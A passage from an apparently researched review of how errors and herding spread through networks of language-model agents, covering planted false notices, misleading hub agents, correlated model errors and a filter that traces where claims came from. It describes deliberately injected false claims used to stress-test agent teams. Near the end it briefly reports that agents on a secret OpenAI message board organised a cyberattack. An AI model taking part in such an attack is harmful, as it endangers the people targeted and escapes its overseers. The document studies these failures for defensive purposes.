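| Everyone linked | 99 | 0.003 | 4.66 times |

The ring and the star have almost the same number of links, 100 and 99, but errors start to grow on the star at a fifth of the transmission rate that the ring requires. These values describe only the beginning of a cascade, because growth slows once many agents rely on the claim and few remain to adopt it.

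### What the spectral radius leaves out

The links in that example run both ways, but links in software often run only one way. If every agent reads exactly $k$ others, the spectral radius is $k$ no matter which ones they read, because if all agents start with a score of 1, every score becomes $k$ in the next round.

Suppose that each of 100 agents reads six others. If they choose at random, each agent has about six readers. Now suppose instead that seven agents are popular, so that each of them reads the other six and the remaining 93 agents each read six of the seven. The spectral radius is still 6, but a popular agent's error reaches about 86 readers in one round, while an error by any of the other 93 reaches nobody. At a transmission rate of 0.04, errors should eventually die out in both networks. In the first round, though, three or four agents would adopt a popular agent's mistake,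 compared with an average of 0.24 for an agent with six readers.

The criterion is even less useful for a one-way pipeline, in which each agent reads only the one before it. The first agent reads nobody, so its score falls to zero, followed by the second agent's and each later agent's in turn. The spectral radius is therefore 0, so by the criterion no error should ever grow. Yet if each agent passes on 90% of the errors it receives, an error at the first of six steps reaches the last step 59% of the time.

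Adding links may also lower the transmission rate, since each source tends to have less influence when there are more of them. If the rate is inversely proportional to the number of sources, as it would be for an agent that averages them, then $\beta\rho(A)$ is the same for six links as for 99, and density has no effect on whether an error grows. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to real teams and estimated transmission rates of 0.92 in a layered pipeline, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a decentralised mesh. This dilution of influence could explain the mesh's low rate, although the teams may have differed in other ways. The risks from different sources may also not be independent, since Baumann and Starnini's agents hardly ever shared a post when only one of many contacts had shared it.

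The fitted correction rates were between 0 and 0.025. With correction that weak, any network containing a loop is far above the threshold, so the experiments could not test whether the threshold is accurate. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far a small error spreads in six popular software frameworks for coordinating agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

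In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams where some agents had the job of reviewing the others' work. How quickly the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In pipelines such as LangChain and MetaGPT, it advanced one agent at a time. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a coordinator directs the workers, it spread to most of the team once the coordinator adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where agents broadcast to one another, nearly every agent had adopted it within three steps.

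Where an error started also mattered. In both coordinator-based frameworks, an error that began with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% of the team in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. The network, and therefore its spectral radius, was the same wherever the error began. Evidently, a coordinator can stop errors that come from workers, even though it spreads its own.

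These results probably overstate the danger of ordinary mistakes, because the notice came from an agent's own instructions, which language models tend to weight more heavily than messages from other agents. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final product.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, but their evidence for this is weak. Teams corrected at step 2 had produced an average of one round of faulty work, compared with 3.9 rounds for teams corrected at step 6. This measure counts the faulty work that accumulates before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

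### Blocking errors without blocking discoveries

A coordinator that blocks workers' mistakes may also block their correct answers. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how both wrong and right answers spread through teams of six GPT-3.5 agents working on multiple-choice exam questions. They took 500 questions that a team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer changed. They then took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. In both tests they compared networks ranging from a chain to one that linked every agent to every other.

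A single error had the most influence in the fully linked network and up to 19% less in the chain. Correct answers also had more influence when there were more links, with 10.5% more in the fully linked network than in the chain. Networks with an intermediate number of links gave the most accurate answers overall.

The measure of influence makes dense networks look safer than they are. Shen and colleagues divided each changed answer by the square root of the agent's number of links. A changed answer therefore counted for 0.45 if the agent had five links, as in the full network, but for 0.71 if the agent had two, as in the middle of a chain. Without this weighting, the difference between the full network and the chain must have been larger than 19%.

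Moderate density improved accuracy only slightly. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, teams of GPT-4o agents averaged 82.2% when every agent was linked to every other, 84.5% in a chain and 85.3% with random links. Han and colleagues found the opposite trend in their fact-checking groups, where average accuracy was higher in the denser network.

Another test by Shen and colleagues does not fit the claim that sparse networks resist errors. When they gave one GPT-4o agent corrupted instructions, accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in chains and trees, possibly because everything from earlier agents has to pass through the corrupted one and later agents have no other source to compare it with. Few agents in a chain read a mistake directly, so few can catch it.

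Information can disappear where branches of a network meet. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents preparing to deploy software. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, and another, working from different information, names a different image. A third combines their work into a complete, valid deployment file that doesn't contain the verified image, so checking only whether the file is valid would miss the problem.

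The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. In 232 of them, one agent received an identifier that the team had to preserve exactly, and the test measured how far it travelled through the network. With GPT-4.1 mini, the identifier got almost all the way in fully linked teams, 78% of the way in branching trees and only 50% of the way in networks with merging branches. Across four models, each step lost the identifier between 1.6 and 5 times as often in merging networks as in simple chains. Longer paths did not explain the difference. In many failures, the identifier had arrived through one branch but was missing from the merged version.

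The comparison has two limits. Mazumder and colleagues matched the tasks by subject and complexity, but they wrote each one for a particular network, and reviewing code in sequence is a different job from gathering opinions from a group. The test is also easy for a fully linked team, because the agent that knows the identifier can send it straight to the last agent.

In another set of tasks, the researchers gave one agent a false fact and measured the share of later responses it influenced, which ranged from 18% with GPT-4.1 mini to 40% with Llama 3.1 8B. The network's structure made a statistically significant difference only for Llama, though GPT-4.1 mini narrowly missed the cut-off. On the same benchmark, the structure strongly affected whether true information survived but had no clear effect on how false information spread in three of the four models. This conflicts with Shen and colleagues'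 finding that denser networks spread more errors. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflict, since a false technical claim in an engineering job can influence later work without changing a final answer.

### Why some errors grow and others fade

Two studies with the same lead author seem to disagree about whether errors grow at all. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran six agents for five rounds on 1,317 questions, some about common misconceptions and some about general knowledge. The agents ran GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. With deliberately planted errors, the results were:

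| Network | Share of claims that were false | False claims in the last round relative to the first | Average cascade size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 times | 2.1 |
| Everyone linked | 12.6% | 1.37 times | 4.8 |
| With hubs | 13.9% | 1.45 times | 5.6 |

Errors grew on all three networks, and most on the one with hubs. But a network of six agents has little room for real hubs, so the gap between the last two rows is weak evidence about large networks. Without planted errors, false claims did not increase over the five rounds.

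Jamshidi also uses a spectral radius, but of a matrix $P$ that combines the network with the probability that each agent adopts another's claims. Errors should fade if $\rho(P)<1$ and grow if $\rho(P)>1$. Xie and colleagues' condition reduces to this one when agents keep nothing from one round to the next, because the correction rate is then 1. Jamshidi also reports the average number of further false claims that each false claim produces, which is a related measure. On the ring it was 0.86, so errors should have faded, but false claims rose by 18%. This may be because agents also make new mistakes of their own, which neither condition includes.

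In the other study, unsupported claims became less common as agents passed work along. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Later agents may have removed some correct statements along with doubtful ones, or replaced precise statements with vaguer ones.

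The two results can both be right, because the errors were of different kinds. The chains contained the models' own mistakes on well-documented topics, where the next agent often knows the right answer. Planted errors are harder to remove if someone chooses them to be believable. Xie and colleagues' outdated notice was harder still, because general knowledge can't tell an agent where a company keeps its data. A chain of agents that improves an encyclopaedia article could therefore still pass on a wrong file path. The correction rate depends on what the agents can check, which may be why it was almost zero in Xie and colleagues' teams.

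### When agents never read each other

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that error amplification was by far the largest in teams whose members didn't communicate. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and using a command line. The fourth column below is calculated from the average success rates.

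| Team | Who reads whom | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported error amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the outputs together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Everyone reads everyone | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator and workers, with some links between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
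| Centralised | A coordinator and workers only | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple bound on how much more often a team fails than a single agent. Suppose $n$ agents work on separate parts of a job, each fails with probability $p$, and one failure spoils the whole. The job then fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$, so the team fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. For example, if three agents each fail 10% of the time, the job fails 27% of the time, or 2.7 times as often. Kim and colleagues' largest teams had nine agents, so the figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes.

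Their figure instead measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from logs of what the agents wrote. The figure is hard to interpret for independent teams, because those teams don't coordinate and they recorded no coordination failures in them. They put the ratio of actual failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. After they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict performance.

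The independent teams still did worst on average. Contagion cannot be the reason, because no agent read another's work. The program that joined their outputs did not compare them or take a vote, so every mistake went into the result. Isolation keeps the agents' opinions independent, which raises the group's effective sample size (the number of independent opinions to which the group is equivalent), but the group benefits only if a later step compares the answers. The study also put teams in general at a disadvantage, because the members of each team had to share the same total budget that a single agent had to itself.

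The task mattered more than the architecture, and a spectral radius would not show the task's effect. In financial analysis, where agents could research news, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents.

Kim and colleagues' results also seem to contradict the finding that merging points lose information. Centralised teams failed to use something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 16% to 25% for single agents. But the coordinators in these centralised teams could go back to the workers over several rounds. In Mazumder and colleagues' merging networks, information mostly flowed one way, so an agent that received two conflicting inputs had less chance to ask which was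 right.

### Tracing and filtering errors

Rewiring a team can disrupt the way it works, so Xie and colleagues left the network alone and put a filter between the agents. The filter tracks the ancestry of claims. It splits each message into single statements and compares them with a graph that records earlier statements, where they came from, and which of them support or contradict one another. It then treats each statement in one of three ways:

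- If the statement follows from confirmed ones, the filter lets it through and adds it to the confirmed set.
- If it contradicts a confirmed statement, the filter sends it back to its author with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- If it does neither, the filter either marks it as uncertain and passes it on, or checks it against outside evidence first.

Checking every uncertain statement uses a lot of resources, so the filter has a middle setting that checks only those from the most influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers. The same software can search old logs to find where an error began.

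Xie and colleagues tested the filter by planting false claims in three of the frameworks. The filter kept the claim out of the final product in about nine runs in ten, compared with only about a third of runs when agents were asked to review their own work. Two other defences, one that screened whole messages and one that restricted which agent could act next, stopped the false claim in roughly three-quarters of runs, but largely by halting work. With either of them, fewer than one run in six produced a usable, uncontaminated result. For each such result, the ancestry filter used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review, depending on how much it checked.

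When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that blocks false statements, the filter did hardly better than no defence and still used a lot of computation. Filtering individual statements also worked much better than filtering whole messages, probably because a message with one false statement usually contains useful work too.

Jamshidi tested a defence that gives less weight to agents with a record of false claims, checks claims against outside evidence, and disconnects the least reliable agents. Together these measures cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Checking alone reduced it to 8.9%, more than either of the other measures did alone. The strictest setting for disconnection removed about two of the six agents and left the fewest false claims. But accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 86.7% under a milder setting, evidently because the removed agents had also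 been contributing correct answers.

Both defences depend on a reliable checker. Xie and colleagues' filter used a knowledge base they had built themselves, and a team working on a new problem may have nothing comparable. Much like a hub, a checker that examines everyone's messages can also affect the whole team with its mistakes. In Jamshidi's experiments, a checker biased towards accepting false claims did more damage than one or two compromised agents. With an ancestry filter, a single wrong confirmation could be especially hard to undo, because the filter would then send back any later statement that contradicted it, including the correction.

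## Herding and the loss of independent information

Unlike an error cascade, which starts with a mistake that other agents repeat, herding can lead a group to the wrong choice even when every agent judges sensibly from what it knows. An agent that follows others no longer reveals its own evidence, so a thousand agents that agree may provide no more information than the first two did.

### Two choices that decide for everyone

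Suppose that agents decide in turn whether to adopt a new software library, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. It sees what earlier agents chose but not their test results. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this kind of situation in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, work through a simple version:

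1. The first agent follows its test.
2. The second agent can infer the first one's test result from its choice. If its own test agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents both adopted the library, the third adopts it too, whatever its own test shows. If both rejected it, so does the third.
4. If the first two made different choices, those choices cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

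The third agent has good reason to ignore its own test, because two adoptions raise the probability that the library is good to 75%, and a bad test result would lower that only to 57%. Since the third agent would adopt the library either way, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and faces the same evidence the third did. The same is true of every later agent, and this pattern is called an *information cascade*.

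If the library is in fact good, the probabilities develop as follows:

| After | Cascade on the right choice | Cascade on the wrong choice | No cascade yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 agents | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 agents | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 agents | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Limit | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

For tests with accuracy $p$, the probability of ending up on the right choice is:

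$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

This formula does not include the number of agents. A crowd of a million is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent that sees nobody else. A majority vote among three agents that don't see one another's choices is wrong 22% of the time, and among 101 such agents it is wrong only about once in 77,000 votes.

### What agents pass on

The million agents have plenty of evidence between them, but they share little of it. If each agent could also see earlier test results, the shared evidence would keep growing and the crowd would almost certainly settle on the right choice. Software agents can allow this by attaching test results to their recommendations.

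More detailed answers can also help, because an agent that reports a probability reveals more than one that says yes or no, but extra options do not always help. Suppose that agents must state the probability that the library is good, can answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, and lose points according to the square of their error. After one test, an agent believes the probability is either 30% or 70%, and both are closer to 50% than to 0% or 100%. The first agent therefore answers 50% whatever its test showed, as does every agent after it, and the group learns nothing.

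Banerjee's model shows that even a continuous range of answers may not prevent a cascade. Its agents look for one point on a line and are rewarded only if they choose it exactly. An agent that chooses a point close to an earlier agent's choice gets nothing if that choice was right, so it either copies the choice or ignores it. AI agents looking for a file path or an account number face much the same problem, because a nearly correct answer is useless.

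### Breaking a cascade, or preventing one

An information cascade is easy to break. If someone publishes a single bad test result after the first two adoptions, the next agent's belief drops to 57%, low enough for its own test to change its choice again. The language model groups in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments could be much harder to sway, because their agents followed the majority for its own sake. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise distinguish cascades from groups that punish dissent or whose members dislike standing out. New evidence may therefore be enough to stop herding when agents are inferring information from others' choices, but not when they are simply conforming.

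A better-informed agent can make a cascade worse if it goes first. Suppose the first agent's test is 71% accurate and everyone knows this. Every later agent then defers to it, even when its own test disagrees, so the crowd is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts still use a similar order. A team of software agents could likewise have its coordinator speak last.

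Stubbornness can help the group. If agents follow their own tests instead of tossing a coin whenever the evidence is balanced, the group is right 84% of the time. People seem to have some of this stubbornness. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis of many such experiments, which found that people followed their own information more often than was best for them.

A harness can protect independence more directly by having some agents answer before they read any other agent's answer. If nine agents do this, a majority of them is right 90% of the time, and every later agent that sees all nine answers can do at least that well.

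These calculations assume that agents know when others are copying. An agent that treats every earlier choice as separate evidence would count 1,000 adoptions as 1,000 good test results. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that such agents give early movers too much influence and go wrong more often. The density of the network can substantially change their chance of learning the truth, although it makes no difference to averaging agents in large networks.

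### How many opinions a group really has

Averaging agents keep revising their views rather than deciding in a fixed order, so the first movers don't decide for the rest. The group can still lose information if a few members have too much influence. Under Golub and Jackson's condition, a growing crowd is wise only if the most influential agent's share of influence shrinks to zero. For a group of a given size, the effective sample size measures how much information remains.

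Suppose that the agents start with independent estimates whose errors all have variance $s^2$. If agent $i$ ends up with influence $\pi_i$, the group's final estimate has variance $s^2\sum_i \pi_i^2$. An average of $N$ independent, equally weighted estimates would have variance $s^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

When links are mutual and equally weighted, an agent's influence is proportional to its degree $d_i$, so this becomes:

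$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

For 100 agents, that gives:

| Network | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- |
| Six links each | 100 |
| Ten agents with 50 links, the rest with five | 33 |
| Star | 4 |

In a star network of 100 agents, the hub has 99 links and every other agent has one, so the hub's first guess gets half the weight in the final estimate. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective sample size of a star never exceeds four. If each agent also counts its own view as one more equal link, the effective sample size of this network is still only between eight and nine.

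Limiting how many others each agent reads does not prevent this. In the earlier example of seven popular agents, every agent reads six others, but no agent reads the 93 unpopular ones. Their first guesses therefore have no lasting influence, and the effective sample size is seven. The degree formula does not apply here because the links run one way, and using the number of sources as the degree would incorrectly give 100. A limit on reading keeps an agent's context from overflowing, but the group also needs some limit on how many agents rely on the same source.

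Equal influence is best only if all the agents are equally accurate. Otherwise, each agent's influence should be proportional to $1/s_i^2$, so an agent whose errors have half the variance of another's should have twice the influence. Agents often cannot tell how accurate their contacts are, and *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) gives this as one reason why simple averaging can be inefficient.

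### Exposure and influence

Even a well-balanced network can have a small effective sample size if agents use only part of what they could read. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *exposure*, the messages available to an agent, from *realised influence*, the weight the agent gives each source.

They calculate that weight in two steps. Each source $j$ gets a score from reader $i$:

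$$s_{ij} = E_{ij}\,c_j$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the reader's exposure to the source, and $c_j$ is the source's *social power*, which is higher if influential agents read it. The source's share of the reader's attention is then:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/w}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/w}}$$

The *attention width* $w$ determines how far the strongest source crowds out the others. At a width of 1, each source receives attention in proportion to its score. Narrower attention favours the strongest source, and wider attention evens out the shares. The harness then shows the reader the fewest messages that together account for 90% of its attention. For three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives:

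| Attention width | Shares of attention | Messages shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99%, 1%, 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 81%, 15%, 4% | 2 |
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 3 |
| 10 | 35%, 33%, 32% | 3 |

If attention is narrow and all the other agents score the same hub highest, they copy it, and the hub copies the source it scores highest. Liu and colleagues proved that, for averaging agents, the effective sample size is then at most eight, however large the group, and approaches two as attention narrows further. With very wide attention and mutual links, the effective sample size approaches the value given by the degree formula, so wide attention alone cannot produce a wise crowd on a network with large hubs.

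In calculations for groups of 12 agents, the effective sample size rose from 3.0 to 9.8 on networks with hubs as attention widened. On networks where every agent had the same number of links, the effective sample size was 12 at any width. Narrow attention did little harm unless agents were drawn to the same source. In a separate test, agents running a small Qwen model estimated a number, and the large errors disappeared when the researchers removed social power from the scores.

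The theory also fit the estimates of real models fairly well. Its predicted weighted average accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' final estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average of the starting values.

### Groups with a mistaken hub

Liu and colleagues then used puzzles in which each agent has a different clue. In one, a team must flee a chemical spill to one of three shelters. Everyone knows the evacuation plan lists Maple Lodge as safe. One agent knows that the road there has washed out, another that the cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, and a third that Cedar Station has a working radio. The hub had the clue about the cloud and argued for Maple Lodge. An agent that read only the hub's message agreed with it, but chose Cedar Station after also reading the other two clues.

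In the main experiment, the hub was committed to a wrong answer and read nobody. The team also adapted Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden liar, and made the liar the hub. As a control, they repeated both tasks without the misleading hub. The table gives the share of correct group answers at widths of 0.1 (narrow) and 10 (wide):

| Task | Misleading hub, narrow | Misleading hub, wide | Control, narrow | Control, wide |
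| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clue puzzles, 8 agents | 8% | 73% | 58% | 72% |
| Werewolf, 6 agents | 0% | 87% | 71% | 91% |
| Werewolf, 16 agents | 0% | 59% | 16% | 59% |
| Clue puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 55% | 33% |

The results in every row but the last came from Qwen2.5 7B. Adding agents did not help at the narrow width. On the clue puzzles, groups of 24 did no better than groups of eight.

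The first two rows are mainly evidence about capture by a hub, because narrow attention reduced accuracy by only 14 to 20 percentage points without the misleading hub. The 16-agent Werewolf groups are better evidence that narrow attention loses information by itself. Their accuracy was only 16% even when nobody was trying to mislead them. In a larger group, an agent that reads one or two messages misses more of the clues.

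When the hub was not misleading, wide attention lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 55% to 33%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Under the same conditions, Qwen2.5 7B, the stronger reasoner on these puzzles, improved from 58% to 72%.

The harness also set the attention width. At the narrow width, it withheld most messages, so the agents could not use the clues in them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a harness selecting messages by popularity, not how many messages a model would ignore if it received them all.

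Averaging also cannot explain why groups with a misleading hub recovered when attention was wide. Under DeGroot's rule, if an agent never changes its view, everyone who reads it, directly or through others, eventually adopts that view, even if they pay it little attention. The real groups had only four or five rounds, and their agents could recognise that a washed-out road ruled out a shelter.

Other tasks gave weaker results. In a debate where agents kept their own answers, wider attention raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%. In a fishing game where agents had to avoid emptying a lake, all groups succeeded at every attention width, since no agent had private information that the others needed.

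A hub can also be useful if it is more capable than the other agents. In a task where neighbouring agents had to choose different colours, groups with two strong agents among many weak ones made fewer mistakes when the strong agents were hubs. The advantage grew from 1.5 fewer conflicts with eight agents to 10.6 fewer with 50. But in a coding task with separate subtasks, putting the strong agent at the hub helped in one run and hurt in another.

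### A price on attention

To limit a source's total influence without banning hubs, Liu and colleagues gave each source a price, starting at 1. The rule works as follows:

1. Each reader divides a source's usual weight by its price, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. The program adds up the attention that each source received from all readers.
3. It multiplies the source's price by that total.

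The price of a source that received 20 readers' worth of attention is therefore multiplied by 20, while the price of one that received a fifth of a reader's worth falls to a fifth. Prices stop changing when every source receives one reader's worth. Agents that average what they read then all have equal influence, so the effective sample size equals the size of the group.

Suppose 99 agents each give a hub 90% of their attention and split the rest evenly among the others, while the hub reads everyone equally. The effective sample size is then 4.4. After one price change, the hub's share of each reader's attention falls to about 1%, and the effective sample size rises to almost 100.

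With prices fully adjusted, groups of eight agents at the narrow attention width solved 67% of the clue puzzles and groups of 24 solved 62%, despite the misleading hub. In Werewolf, accuracy rose from zero to 55% with six agents but only to 24% with 16. Changing the prices once per round worked nearly as well on the clue puzzles, but accuracy reached only 18% in the larger Werewolf groups, which had fewer rounds. When attention was already wide, pricing sometimes made results worse.

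The rule does not depend on accuracy, so it restrains an accurate source as much as an inaccurate one. Liu and colleagues describe a version that gives more accurate agents larger shares, but it requires knowing beforehand how accurate each agent is. The rule also assigns shares by account rather than by independent opinion, so an attacker with 50 accounts would be entitled to 50 shares. Fifty copies of one model would also receive 50 shares, even if they all made the same mistake.

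### Models that make the same mistakes

The effective sample size formula assumes independent errors. If every pair of agents has errors with correlation $\rho$, an equally weighted group of $n$ has:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
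| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many agents join. This limit can apply even if the agents never read one another's messages, because a shared model acts rather like a hidden source that they all consult. A map of their messages would not show that source.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

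Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Some of the overlap may come from wrong answers that any reader would find plausible, or from errors in the answer key, but the models' votes are no more independent if it does.

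Shared errors also make agents less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer. An agent reviewing work produced by the same model is therefore likely to miss some of the mistakes.

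In their hiring simulation, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, because the models' rankings were correlated. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, since some applicants are a poor match for the job. But an applicant whom one model underrates has fewer second chances than the number of firms suggests.

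Better models may increase the risk to a group even as they reduce each agent's errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) calls the part of the risk that remains in a large group the *risk floor*, which is the correlation between agents' errors multiplied by the variance of a single agent's errors. If an upgrade lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8 but raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, the floor rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the group's average becomes less reliable. The paper found that more capable models traded more alike, but did not establish why. Possible causes include overlapping training data and training towards answers that people prefer.

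Agents that share a model can still have independent evidence. Liu and colleagues' agents mostly shared one model, but each had its own clue, so pooling their messages helped. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. Ordinary deterministic software does the calculations, so the methods can differ even if all the agents run the same language model. Sharing a model is riskier when the agents judge one another's portfolios, where a shared error could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends mixing models from different families.

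### Traders that follow their own information

Language models do not always herd, and in one well-known trading experiment they herded less than people did. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with language models an experiment that two economists had run with 32 financial professionals. The asset is normally worth 50, but there is a 15% chance that an event changes its value to 0 or 100. If that happens, traders receive private signals that are right 70% of the time. They also see the current price and all earlier trades. Each trader says what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The program then picks one trader to act, and the price adjusts.

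A trader in an information cascade ignores its private signal and would make the same trade whether that signal was good or bad. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with around 20% for the professionals. The models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they usually traded against the crowd.

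The models acted independently partly because they overlooked useful evidence. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the accuracy of its own signal to value the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. With the earlier trades included, the expected values were 96 and 83, so buying was right after either signal. The price was below both values because the party setting it received no signal and did not know whether an event had occurred.

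Ignoring earlier trades costs the individual trader money but helps anyone studying the trades, because each trade based on a trader's own signal adds evidence. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making profitable decisions, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and only when doing so was profitable. Including trades against the crowd and trades when there was no clear majority, the models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 59% of decisions, compared with 12% for the professionals in that version of the experiment. A few lines of instructions reversed the difference between the models and human traders, and a trading firm would have good reason to write such instructions.

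The models also got confused when red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models would have bought on bad news and sold on good news. All four models (two versions of Claude Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) are now old.

These results seem to contradict the conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, but the agents in those experiments had no private evidence to weigh against the majority. Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal with a stated accuracy, which made the calculation easy. The form of the social information may also matter. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their context. It also describes a simulated market where optimism spread among up to 1,000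 agents and produced bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated another classic market experiment, and behaviour differed widely between models. Nobody has yet tested which of these patterns dominates in live markets. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), nobody has tested whether agents herd more in a crisis either.

Traders that don't herd can still all trade the same way. In the version where models followed their signals 97% of the time overall, three of the four models followed theirs in every decision. Their trades differed because the experiment gave them independent signals. If they had all drawn their signal from the same news story, they would have bought or sold together without looking at one another's trades.

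Real investors show signs of this when they share a tool. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He studied individual investors' trading during ChatGPT outages. Measures of disagreement about a given stock rose, and a measure of how much trading moved together across stocks was about a third lower than in comparison periods. The investors were people using a chatbot rather than autonomous agents, but the outages removed a shared source of advice without cutting the investors' links to one another.

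## Hubs and shared message boards in real agent populations

In most experiments, researchers decide whose messages each agent can read. In 2026, two much larger groups of agents formed unplanned networks, one on a social media site for agents and the other on a secret message board at OpenAI. Agents on the social media site mostly commented without answering one another, while those on the message board organised a cyberattack within three days.

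### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 accounts wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The first comment on a post typically arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments had no reply.

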